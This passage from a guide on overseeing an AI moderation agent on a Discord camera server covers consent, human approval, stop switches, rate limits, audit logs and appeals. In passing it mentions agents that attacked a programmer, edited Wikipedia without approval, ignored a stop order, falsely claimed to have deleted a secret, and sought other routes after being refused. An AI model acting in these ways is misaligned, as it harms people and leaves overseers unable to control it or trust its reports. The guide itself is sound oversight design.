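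Neither method helps people outside the community. A member may accuse a courier by name or mention a brother's illness, and the agent will read it. The earlier case of Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, shows how badly someone can be hurt without having a say. Since moderators can't get outsiders' consent, they have to limit what the agent does with information about those people. It shouldn't search for them or keep notes on them, and they should be able to reach a human moderator without joining the server.

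### The argument that staying is consent

A moderator might answer a complaint about the agent by pointing out that nobody has to stay. As a full argument, this has four premises:

1. Members know that the agent moderates the server and what it can do.
2. They can leave without unreasonable cost.
3. Anyone who knows about an arrangement, could leave and stays has agreed to it.
4. The arrangement is still the one they knew about.

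If all four are true, the members who stay have consented.

The first premise fails for anyone who missed the announcement. If 1,500 of the 5,000 members open it, the argument applies to at most those 1,500. A line in the server's rules and a clear label on the agent's account would reach more people. A sentence in every removal message would also help, but members would then learn about the agent only after it had acted against them.

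Some communities already expect this kind of openness from their members. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among those present both times, the share with a rule about AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, it was 17%. The rules concern content that members post, and some require members to disclose their use of AI. A community that requires this disclosure would find it hard to justify hiding its own AI moderator.

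Concealment can also damage relations between members. Lloyd and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted one another less when they merely suspected AI use. The agent that edited Wikipedia without approval disclosed that it was an AI only after volunteers had recognised its writing. If members of the camera server discovered a hidden agent in the same way, they might wonder which other accounts were people.

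The public strongly favours disclosure in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers an August 2026 survey in which fewer than 6% of respondents opposed any of several disclosure requirements, such as making schools reveal when AI evaluates students. The survey doesn't show whether people would want a notice about every spam filter.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the member. Someone who joined the camera server yesterday would lose almost nothing by leaving. Someone who joined six years ago may have friends there, a reputation as an honest seller and access to repair instructions that exist nowhere else. A similar server with its own 30-day rule would make them wait a month before selling anything. Members of a support group could lose much more by leaving.

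The third premise, that staying in a community shows agreement, is the hardest to defend. Members may stay because they approve of the agent, or because they like the other members more than they dislike the agent, and moderators can't tell which from the member list. Staying would be better evidence of agreement if objecting were as easy as saying nothing, for example through an anonymous poll. But moderators would then be relying on the poll rather than on who stayed.

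The fourth premise becomes false when the agent changes. An agent that only flagged messages in March may be timing people out by June. A provider can also replace the model without anyone on the server doing anything. Members would soon stop reading if moderators announced every update, so it makes more sense to announce only changes to what the agent can do or where members' messages go, early enough for people to object.

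One argument against requiring members' consent to an AI moderator is that communities don't ask members to approve each new human moderator either. In *AI, Server Management!*, an undated thread on Discord's support site, a user asks the company to let its chatbot Clyde issue bans and timeouts. Another user compares this to handing a full set of keys to a random child. The first user replies that servers already take that risk when they promote people they don't know.

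The comparison is fair, and it suggests that volunteer moderation has never depended much on individual consent. Members tolerate human moderators because they think somebody has to do the job and these people have a reasonable claim to it. An agent may earn the same acceptance, but it brings in an outside company and reads far more than any volunteer could, so members' acceptance of Ines or Paul doesn't automatically extend to it.

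### How people judge AI, human and mixed decisions

In the summer of 2023, Martel and colleagues asked a sample of 3,000 people, matched to the US population, who should decide whether a post on a platform such as Facebook is harmfully misleading. Each person rated 20 hypothetical decision-makers. The researchers told them to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, which is the position a muted member is usually in. Five questions about matters such as fairness and trustworthiness produced an average rating from 1 to 7. These averages come from the study's regression results:

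| Decision-maker | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three people from a politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The algorithm scored 1.20 points below the experts but only 0.18 below the three users, who are the closest match on this list to volunteer moderators. The match is loose, because members may have known their moderators for years, whereas these users were picked at random. The algorithm also scored slightly above the head of the company. People's low opinion of automated decisions therefore doesn't mean they would prefer every human alternative.

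The study is a limited guide to chat servers. Respondents rated an unspecified "computer algorithm", not an agent that could explain itself, and they did so in 2023. They were also thinking about misinformation, where expertise matters more than it does for an advert in the wrong channel.

A more recent Austrian study, Wiesner's *Tackling (misleading) incivility online* (2026), surveyed a representative sample of 572 internet users about comment moderation. Participants judged invented cases that varied in whether the moderator was a human or an AI, whether the moderator gave an explanation and what action followed. According to Barr's summary on the University of Vienna's website, *Tackling misleading incivility online*, participants trusted human moderators more overall. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the difference could be small. Participants generally favoured deleting insults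 but countering misinformation with a reply, and their views on censorship strongly influenced their choices.

Neither study tested a human and an AI working together. The best evidence on that comes from research on courts. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than a human, but overall the gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if that person barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 participants, also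 found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, and hybrid decisions as about as fair as human ones.

A ten-minute timeout is very different from a prison sentence, but the result should still make moderators cautious about relying on members' approval. If the camera server's team named a moderator as the agent's reviewer, members would probably consider the arrangement fairer even if the reviewer approved everything after a glance, so their approval wouldn't show that the review protected anyone.

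An earlier experiment suggests that people's doubts about AI moderators depend on how clear the case is. Nearly 400 participants, who believed they were testing a new social media site, saw a harassing comment that an AI, other users or an unnamed source had moderated. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that participants were more likely to question the AI's decision and accountability only when the comment was ambiguous. Members of the camera server may likewise care little who removes "free nitro" spam but object if an agent intervenes in a quarrel between regulars.

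### What people do after a removal

People may react differently to a real removal than to one in a survey. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million moderation messages to 9.3 million Reddit users from January 2021 to December 2025. They classified a sender as a bot if the username contained "bot" or "auto", as a shared team account if it contained "modteam", and otherwise as a personal account.

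The researchers then compared each user's behaviour before and after the message. A user's self-censorship score was high if they posted much less than before, and their resistance score was high if moderators kept having to act against them. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the third follows from them:

**compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)**

Users withdrew less after a message from a bot. Their average self-censorship score was 0.072 lower than after a message from a personal account and 0.085 lower than after one from a team account. Compliance was 0.045 and 0.078 higher, respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users feel a bot is applying a rule but a person is judging them. They didn't measure how users felt, so this is only a possible explanation.

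Bots and people also deal with different cases. In the study, about 55% of the bots' messages concerned problems with an account, compared with 15% of messages from personal accounts. Harmful or illegal content made up 0.5% of the bots' messages and 3.8% of the personal ones. This difference can't fully explain the advantage for bots, which remained when the researchers compared similar types of violation and was largest for harmful content. Moderators may still have handled the worst cases within each type themselves. A username doesn't show whether a bot uses a language model, so the results may not apply to AI agents.

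The study is some evidence that automated removals don't drive people away more than human ones do, but it isn't evidence that members consent to the bot. A member who is furious with the bot but still needs help with a jammed camera shutter will keep posting and get the same compliance score as one who approves of it.

### Two communities that worried about different things

Moderators may also misjudge what members are worried about. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit communities that became active on 30 January 2026. People in r/openclaw discussed how to install and run OpenClaw agents, while those in r/moltbook discussed Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and people mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo analysed 698 threads, up to 6 February, with a program that groups texts by the words they share. One analyst then matched each of the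 three topics it found to a theme.

In r/openclaw, 55% of the discussion was about human control and 35% was about delegating tasks. In r/moltbook, 20% was about human control and less than 1% was about delegation. The difference between the two communities' distributions was 0.418, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Shi and DiFranzo argue that the two communities meant different things by human control. Members of r/openclaw meant permissions, limits and ways to undo an agent's actions, while members of r/moltbook meant knowing whether an agent had written something, who was responsible for it and whether it deserved to be taken seriously.

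The numbers clearly show that the communities talked about different things, but they are weaker evidence that the r/moltbook community cared mainly about legitimacy and identity. That is the researchers' interpretation, and it comes from neither the measured difference nor the topic label. The analyst labelled 79% of the r/moltbook discussion "Reliability/Execution Risk", although the topic's most typical words included "human", "post", "think" and "people". One week of discussion also can't show whether the difference lasted.

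The distinction is still useful for the camera server. The agent's ten-minute limit addresses a member's fear of being silenced for a month, but not the question of why a program should judge them at all, or whether Ines wrote the polite warning in their inbox. A member with those questions needs to know who wrote the message, who chose the agent and whether the community can remove it.

### Messages that leave the server

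If the agent uses a model on another company's computers, that company receives every message the agent judges. Members knew that Discord and the other members would receive their messages, but they may not have heard of the model provider. Deleting a message from Discord doesn't by itself delete any copy the provider has kept.

Before the moderators ask for consent, they should find out how long the provider keeps messages, who can read them and whether it may use them to train models. Members can't make an informed choice without this information. Policies may differ between a provider's consumer and business services, so the operator needs to check the terms for the specific account the agent uses.

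Old messages are a separate problem. If the agent can search the server's history, it may send the provider messages that members wrote years before anyone proposed an agent. Staying on the server after the announcement can't show that they agreed to this when they wrote those messages. The moderators could restrict the agent to messages posted after an announced date, but it would then miss older evidence about a suspicious seller.

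The server can also send the provider less data. If members report 40 messages a day and the agent reads only those, the provider receives 2% of the total, but the agent will miss any scam that nobody reports. Removing usernames protects members less, since an agent can often identify people without them, as Lermen and colleagues found. Running an open model on the operator's own computer would avoid the provider altogether, but the model would probably be less capable, and members would have to trust one volunteer to keep their messages secure.

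### Ways to give members a choice

A vote is the most obvious way to ask the community, but turnout may be low. If 300 of the camera server's members vote and 240 say yes, the agent has the support of 80% of voters but only 4.8% of members. The team should also hold a separate vote on each permission, because someone may want an agent to flag spam but not to mute people.

A random panel could represent quiet members better. In the study by Martel and colleagues, a panel of three people drawn from a nationally representative pool scored 3.45 for legitimacy. A panel of thirty who had passed a knowledge test and could discuss the content scored 4.21, about the same as the experts. Increasing the panel to 3,000 brought no further benefit. The camera server could therefore invite thirty random members to test the agent on invented cases, which the Botender system lets communities do, and then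 decide whether to accept it. If a fifth of all members objected to the agent, a random panel of thirty would have about a 0.1% chance (0.8³⁰) of including none of them. However, some people will decline, and those who accept may care more about the subject than most.

AI-free channels let people avoid the agent without leaving the community. Discord's channel exceptions can stop an agent from viewing a channel, unless it has the Administrator permission. An agent that can't view a channel can't judge messages there or send them to the provider, but a timeout it issued elsewhere would still stop the member from posting in the channel. Scammers may move there once they notice nobody is watching at night, so the moderators could close the channel to new accounts or limit how often people can post until morning.

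Members could also ask for a person to decide their cases. The agent would then hold a doubtful message for a person to review in the morning, but wouldn't time out its author. Spammers would be the first to ask, so the team might offer this option only to people who have been members for at least 30 days. Unlike an appeal, it applies before any penalty. The provider would still receive these members' messages, because the agent has to read them to find the doubtful ones.

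Where the software allows it, members could subscribe to a moderation service that hides posts only from its own subscribers. This comes closest to individual consent, because each reader chooses the service and can cancel it. If the service wrongly hides a post, the post's author loses those subscribers as readers but can still reach everyone else. The author hasn't agreed to this, but nobody has a right to every reader's attention. The service can't protect people who haven't subscribed, and they may include the newcomers most likely to fall for a scammer posing as a courier.

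## Oversight: review before, during and after an action

A member of the camera server who asks for a person to decide their case gains little if that person agrees to whatever the agent proposes. Oversight protects members only if somebody notices a mistake and has the time and power to correct it.

With **human approval**, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to confirm it. With a **veto delay**, the action goes ahead after a set time unless a person cancels it. **Live monitoring** means a person watches the agent work and can stop it with a switch. **Checking afterwards** means reviewing some or all of the agent's completed actions.

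| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A single action that looks wrong | A decision for every action, and a wait if nobody is there | The reviewer approves out of habit |
| Veto delay | The same, if somebody looks in time | Less attention, but every action takes effect late | Nobody looks, and the action goes ahead |
| Live monitoring | Sudden bursts and other odd behaviour | Somebody's attention for as long as the agent runs | The person is distracted, or the switch doesn't work |
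| Checking afterwards | Patterns, and mistakes that come to light later | As much time as the team chooses to spend | The harm has already happened |

These arrangements differ most when nobody is paying attention. If a human must approve each action, the agent does nothing, while under the other three arrangements it carries on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval screen show people what happens if they don't respond, and that the agent pause in that case. On the camera server, an agent that paused from two until seven in the morning would be idle when the team most needs it.

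### How long review takes

The agent in the earlier example of a large community removed 278 posts a day. If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes about 2.3 hours a day, or 16 hours a week. In a team of six, each volunteer would spend about 23 minutes a day on review.

Thirty seconds is probably enough to review obvious spam but not a quarrel between regulars. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people to report illegal posts with an AI's help. The median report took at least 204 seconds, but that included choosing a law and writing down their reasons. At 204 seconds each, reviewing 278 removals a day would take almost 16 hours.

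Checking a random sample takes much less time. The formula for repeated injection attempts also gives the chance that a sample contains at least one error, with the agent's error rate in place of the attack's success rate. Suppose the moderators have improved the agent so that only 2% of its removals are wrong. Checking 50 removals then takes 25 minutes and has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 149 removals, which takes about 75 minutes.

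Sampling shows how well the agent is doing, but it corrects few of the mistakes. In a week, this agent removes 1,946 posts, about 39 of them wrongly. A weekly check of 50 removals would find one of these mistakes on average, and the other 38 posts would stay down unless somebody complained. Moderators should therefore check every action that could do serious harm and sample only the rest. The camera server's agent proposes about five timeouts a night. At 204 seconds each, checking them all would take two hours a week, or 20 minutes for each moderator.

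Reviewing a sample of removals also can't find the rule-breaking posts that the agent missed. In the original example, the agent left up 9,722 posts a day, 20 of which broke a rule. A random check of 50 of these posts would have only about a 10% chance of including one of the 20, so member reports are a better way to find them.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The 64% figure holds only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to about 40%. One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

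The study by Sekwenz and colleagues tested this on a task close to moderation. Its 450 participants, all in Germany, looked for illegal posts in an invented social media feed and chose which law each one broke. Some saw a single AI suggestion with a short reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, 46% of those who saw one suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the AI was right, those who saw one suggestion did slightly better (87% compared with 82%), but this difference could be due to chance.

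By these figures, a single suggestion produces more correct decisions overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Only 65% of the 278 removals in the original example were correct, so a screen that also gave reasons for leaving each post up would probably have helped. But it might not make moderators more lenient. When the AI pointed to a law that was too broad, participants who saw both sides chose severe penalties at least as often as the others.

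Volunteers with experience of a community may be harder to mislead. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia where software flagged edits that looked damaging. They compared edits that scored just below the threshold for a flag with nearly identical edits just above it. At the lowest threshold, a flag raised the share of edits reverted from about 6% to 17%. At the next threshold, it raised the share from about 25% to 47%.

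This looks like deference but may not be, because other editors were no more likely to dispute the reverts of flagged edits. The flags may have led people to look at bad edits they would otherwise have missed. If so, posts without a flag get less attention, and the camera server's moderators should keep reading some channels without the agent's help.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also gives some reason for optimism. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task that resembled their real work. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to be careful. Moderators know their community and care about it, but *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research in which heavy workloads impaired their attention and judgement.

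### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests may start to approve them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, by default, a separate classifier would check the coding agent's actions instead of the agent asking users to approve each one.

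Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would at work. As Willison notes, the classifier also has limits, since it missed 11% of the commands.

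In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate is not strong evidence of fatigue. Similarly, a moderator who approved 97% of an agent's proposed removals would be approving about the right share if 98% of them were correct, but far too many if only 65% were. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its proposed plans. This suggests that they read some kinds of request more carefully, though they may also reject a plan just because they want a different result.

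People also approve things they shouldn't for reasons other than fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of these overreaching actions, even though they made just 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each.

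People in another group could write rules in advance that allowed a kind of action, forbade it or required asking them first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, everyone in this group who was asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 15 of 31 also let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

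Past approvals are therefore poor evidence that an agent should have more power. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A record of 300 checked proposals can justify letting the camera server's agent issue timeouts only if someone read all of them.

### Fewer requests with better information

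One remedy is to require approval only for actions that could do lasting harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that used its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about eight. A language model made the estimate from limited context. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be very different in moderation, where every deletion without a saved copy is irreversible.

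*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes three tiers of actions: those the software always blocks, those it always allows and those it asks a person about. On the camera server, the agent could flag messages, hold them and issue ten-minute timeouts within its limits without asking. The software would always block role changes, and a person would have to approve a ban. Yan's results suggest the team should settle as many cases as it can in advance, because people who leave a decision for later often say yes when asked.

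The content of the request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
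| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to a statement of the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last screen over the full history is uncertain, because the study was small. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

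Many of those requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had happened before. On the camera server, "time out Tomasz for ten minutes" may seem reasonable to a moderator who doesn't know that the agent has already muted him three times that day over the same joke. The request should include his recent penalties, the post, the rule and any reason not to time him out.

Rejecting a request should also be as easy as approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged. Paying them for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the volunteer who argued against the agent may be its best reviewer.

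### Veto delays

A veto delay suits actions that can wait. If the agent waits four hours before closing an old trades thread, the delay harms nobody. But members can lose money to a scam during the delay, so the agent should hold a scam message immediately and apply the delay only to deleting it permanently.

The delay is a safeguard only if a moderator opens the queue before it ends. If each of the six moderators independently has a 30% chance of doing so in the evening, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Between two and seven in the morning, if each has only a 2% chance, it drops to 11%. The 88% may be too high, because people are less likely to look if they assume that somebody else will. The delay should therefore count only the hours when moderators are usually online. A serious action should lapse if nobody has opened it, which turns the veto into human approval.

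### A stop switch that works

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from approving actions to watching for problems. In the February study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving every action.

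The figures are consistent with that view but don't prove it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and experienced users may have set harder tasks. A coding agent is also easier to oversee than a moderation agent, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

A stop switch must work without the agent's cooperation, because an agent can ignore a "stop" sent as a chat message. According to Yan, the agent ignored its user's order to stop in what appears to be the email deletion at Meta mentioned earlier. The camera server's switch should make the checking layer refuse every request, including any already waiting, and moderators should also be able to remove the bot's role in Discord. They can test both once a month by pressing the switch and then asking the agent to hold a message from a test account.

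A switch can't undo what has already happened, and people take time to reach it. An agent that timed out one member a second would time out 300 people in the five minutes a moderator might take to notice and find a phone. The cap of twelve timeouts an hour would limit that to twelve people.

### Rate limits and automatic suspension

A rate limit, such as the cap on timeouts, blocks any action beyond a fixed number. An alarm alerts the moderators to unusual activity, and automatic suspension removes some of the agent's powers until a person restores them. Suspension is more useful at night, when an alarm may not wake anyone.

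The alarm threshold should reflect the agent's normal rate of timeouts. The camera server's agent proposes about one an hour overnight. If these came at random, six or more in the same hour would happen about once a year, so six is a sensible threshold. In practice, the alarm would go off more often because spammers arrive in groups.

If six timeouts suspended the agent, raiders could sacrifice six accounts to switch it off before the rest arrived. The team could instead count only timeouts of people who have been members for more than 30 days. If the agent times out three of them in one night, the layer should refuse any more timeouts of established members until a moderator has reviewed its actions. The agent could still act against new accounts up to its cap, and keep flagging and holding messages.

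Refused requests are a useful warning too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. On the camera server, three refusals in a row could restrict the agent to flagging until morning. A sudden absence of flags should also trigger an alarm, since an agent that usually raises twenty a day and then raises none has probably broken.

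None of these limits catches slow mistakes, such as one wrongful timeout a week, which the moderators will find only by checking afterwards.

### The audit log

An **audit log** is a record of who did what, when and why, which the agent can't alter. An entry should let a moderator judge the action without asking the agent about it. If the camera server's agent muted the newcomer who offered the free Leica, the entry might look like this:

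| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and action | 03:31, timeout for ten minutes |
| Target | The newcomer's account ID |
| Rule | Rule 4, with the wording in force that night |
| Evidence | Copies of the messages, the link's final address and the memory note about a fake courier |
| Versions | The exact model, prompt and agent software |
| Authorisation | The team's standing approval for short timeouts, with its date |
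| Result | Discord's confirmation that the timeout began, and later that it ended |
| Review | Who checked the action, when, and what they decided |

The checking layer should write the log, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done, as Ash did when it claimed to have deleted the secret. Hossain and colleagues' system works this way, recording each action's actual details and effects and never relying on the agent's account. It also distinguishes between an action that breaks the rules and one for which the evidence is incomplete, so missing information isn't mistaken for compliance. If the model gives a reason for an action, the log can include it, marked as the model's claim.

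The result field matters because a correct decision may never take effect, as when Discord's reviewers cleared accounts that stayed banned. The authorisation field should distinguish standing approval from approval by a named person, so that a later reader can tell whether Ines agreed to a particular timeout or only to the general rule.

The log should be kept where the agent's account can't write to it, and the layer should refuse any action it can't record. The operator could still edit the file, so another moderator should receive a copy automatically. Since the log contains removed posts and private evidence, the team should limit who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

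### When the only moderator awake approves everything

Suppose the camera server's team gives the agent wider powers whenever a moderator is online to approve its requests. Spammers arrive at one in the morning, when Ines is the only moderator awake. Over the next half hour, the agent sends her 60 requests for day-long timeouts, and she approves all of them.

That doesn't prove she was careless, because if 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, there is about a 30% chance that all 60 were right. On average, though, one or two in every 60 would be wrong. If Ines caught only 5% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, she would almost certainly have let them through. Her approval would then have done little except make ten-minute mistakes last a day and put her name on them.

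The team can test how carefully its members review proposals by occasionally adding an obviously wrong one that has no effect if approved, as Anthropic did. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of such proposals would miss two in a row only 4% of the time. The moderators should agree to these tests beforehand, because volunteers may resent being tested secretly.

A better rule for that night would keep the agent's ordinary limits in force whether or not Ines is awake. The agent could hold the spam and mute up to 12 accounts an hour without asking her. She would see the raid as one case with a list of accounts, and could slow the channel with a single decision. After 20 individual approvals in an hour, the software would leave the rest for the morning. Any penalty longer than 10 minutes would need a second moderator, who would see the evidence before seeing what Ines had decided.

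## Appeal and responsibility: what a wrongly punished member can do

Even two careful moderators will sometimes approve a penalty the member didn't deserve. An **explanation** tells the member what happened and why. An **appeal** asks for a review by someone with the power to change the decision. A **remedy** repairs the harm, for example by lifting a ban, reposting a message or correcting an accusation.

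People can get one of these without the others. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) describes Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in New Zealand who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in February 2026. She filed several appeals, sent a legal demand and asked her member of parliament for help. She got the accounts back after nine months but couldn't tell which of these steps had worked. Meta, which owns both platforms, told her only then that a post of her toddler running around on a beach had triggered the suspension. She said Meta could have told her to remove the post instead of taking away all her accounts.

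### Reasons that a model writes

If the camera server's agent times out the newcomer who offered the free Leica and writes, "You offered equipment outside the trades channel," that may not be why it acted. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits its input. If the software prompts it for a reason after the decision, its input includes the post, the rules and the timeout, and it writes something that would justify a timeout. The actual cause may have been the mistaken memory note about a fake courier, but the model has no reliable record of what led to its decision.

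The newcomer would then answer the wrong charge. He might apologise for using the wrong channel while the note stayed in the agent's memory, where it could cause another timeout.

Moderators can test the agent's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If they rerun the post as though it had appeared in the trades channel and the agent still chooses a timeout, the channel can't be the whole reason. They can then remove the memory note and try again. They should repeat each test several times, because the agent's answers may vary even when the input is the same.

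It is safer for ordinary software to assemble the explanation from the audit log. The software can list the rule, the message and the notes the agent had read, without stating which of them led to the decision.

### When the same model judges the appeal

Suppose an agent judges 200 harmless posts. Half contain a joke it doesn't understand, and it misreads those 95% of the time. It misreads the rest 10% of the time. It will wrongly remove about 95 posts from the first group and 10 from the second. If all 105 authors appeal and the same model reads the same text again, it will restore about 5 of the 95 and 9 of the 10. The other 91 appeals will fail, because most of the posts that reach an appeal are ones the model consistently gets wrong.

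The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, also calls an appeal ineffective if it only repeats the same automated process with the same inputs.

A second automated review is more useful when it has new information, such as the rest of the thread or the member's explanation of a joke. But the member appealing has a strong motive to manipulate the model, and a different model may make the same mistakes as the first. A community could let a model grant simple appeals against held messages but leave every rejection to a person. If the model wrongly releases a message, a moderator can take it down again.

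### The complaints against Meta

In 2026, many people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram and that they couldn't reach a person to appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report on Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

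Other bans came with a worse accusation. In CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*, a mother says Meta accused her daughter, a high-school student, of sexually exploiting a minor, though her few posts showed only her artwork or her friends. Meta restored another family's Instagram account about dogs with the message "We got this wrong", but only after a television station intervened. Meta also accused a great-grandmother interviewed for Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* of sexually exploiting a minor. It never told her which post prompted the accusation, but she suspects a photograph of her with her great-grandchild.

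Brazil's government consumer platform received 73,300 complaints about allegedly unjustified suspensions between January and September 2026, nearly seven times as many as in all of 2025, according to Sampi's *Reclamações contra Meta por bloqueios crescem 585% em 2026* (2026). About 90% of complainants said they had already contacted Meta. These figures measure dissatisfaction and don't establish how many of the bans were wrong.

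They also don't show that AI caused the bans. Meta told the Times that its older tools, not the new AI systems, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. In one case Constantin describes, hackers had taken over the accounts before Meta deleted them.

It is harder to establish who decides the appeals. Constantin writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power over them. In its announcement that month, Meta (2026) said that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that expert teams make the final decision. But CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that a woman in Toronto said she could reach only AI chatbots. People who wrote to the Oversight Board also complained of refusals within moments. Meta's statements and these complaints could both be true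 if people decide only the appeals that get past an automated stage.

Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian supported the users' complaints. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), they said some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size, and that it had become much harder to find anyone who could reverse a decision.

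### Meta's error figures

Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Infobae notes that these figures come from internal tests, with no description of what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Even if the error rate is 13% lower, total mistakes would rise if the new systems made over 15% more decisions than people had.

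Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of all content, not of removals. Meta puts the total at hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals. If Meta removed 0.2% of all content, almost half of its removals could be wrong. The report gives no error rate for account bans, and it mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

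### What overturn rates show

An overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions internally to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and that platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million.

A 30% overturn rate on appeal can overstate the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are innocent. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly treated authors appeal and 5% of the others do, a perfect reviewer will receive about 68 appeals and grant 20. The overturn rate is then about 30%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. The posts of the 30 wrongly treated authors who didn't appeal stay removed.

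Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one such body from April 2025 to March 2026. It made these decisions:

| Type of decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 |

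Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for removed posts, 63% for posts left up despite a complaint, and 35% for suspended accounts, though the last figure comes from fewer than 150 cases. Counting the default decisions would raise the overall rate to 88%, but those decisions show only that the platform failed to hand over evidence.

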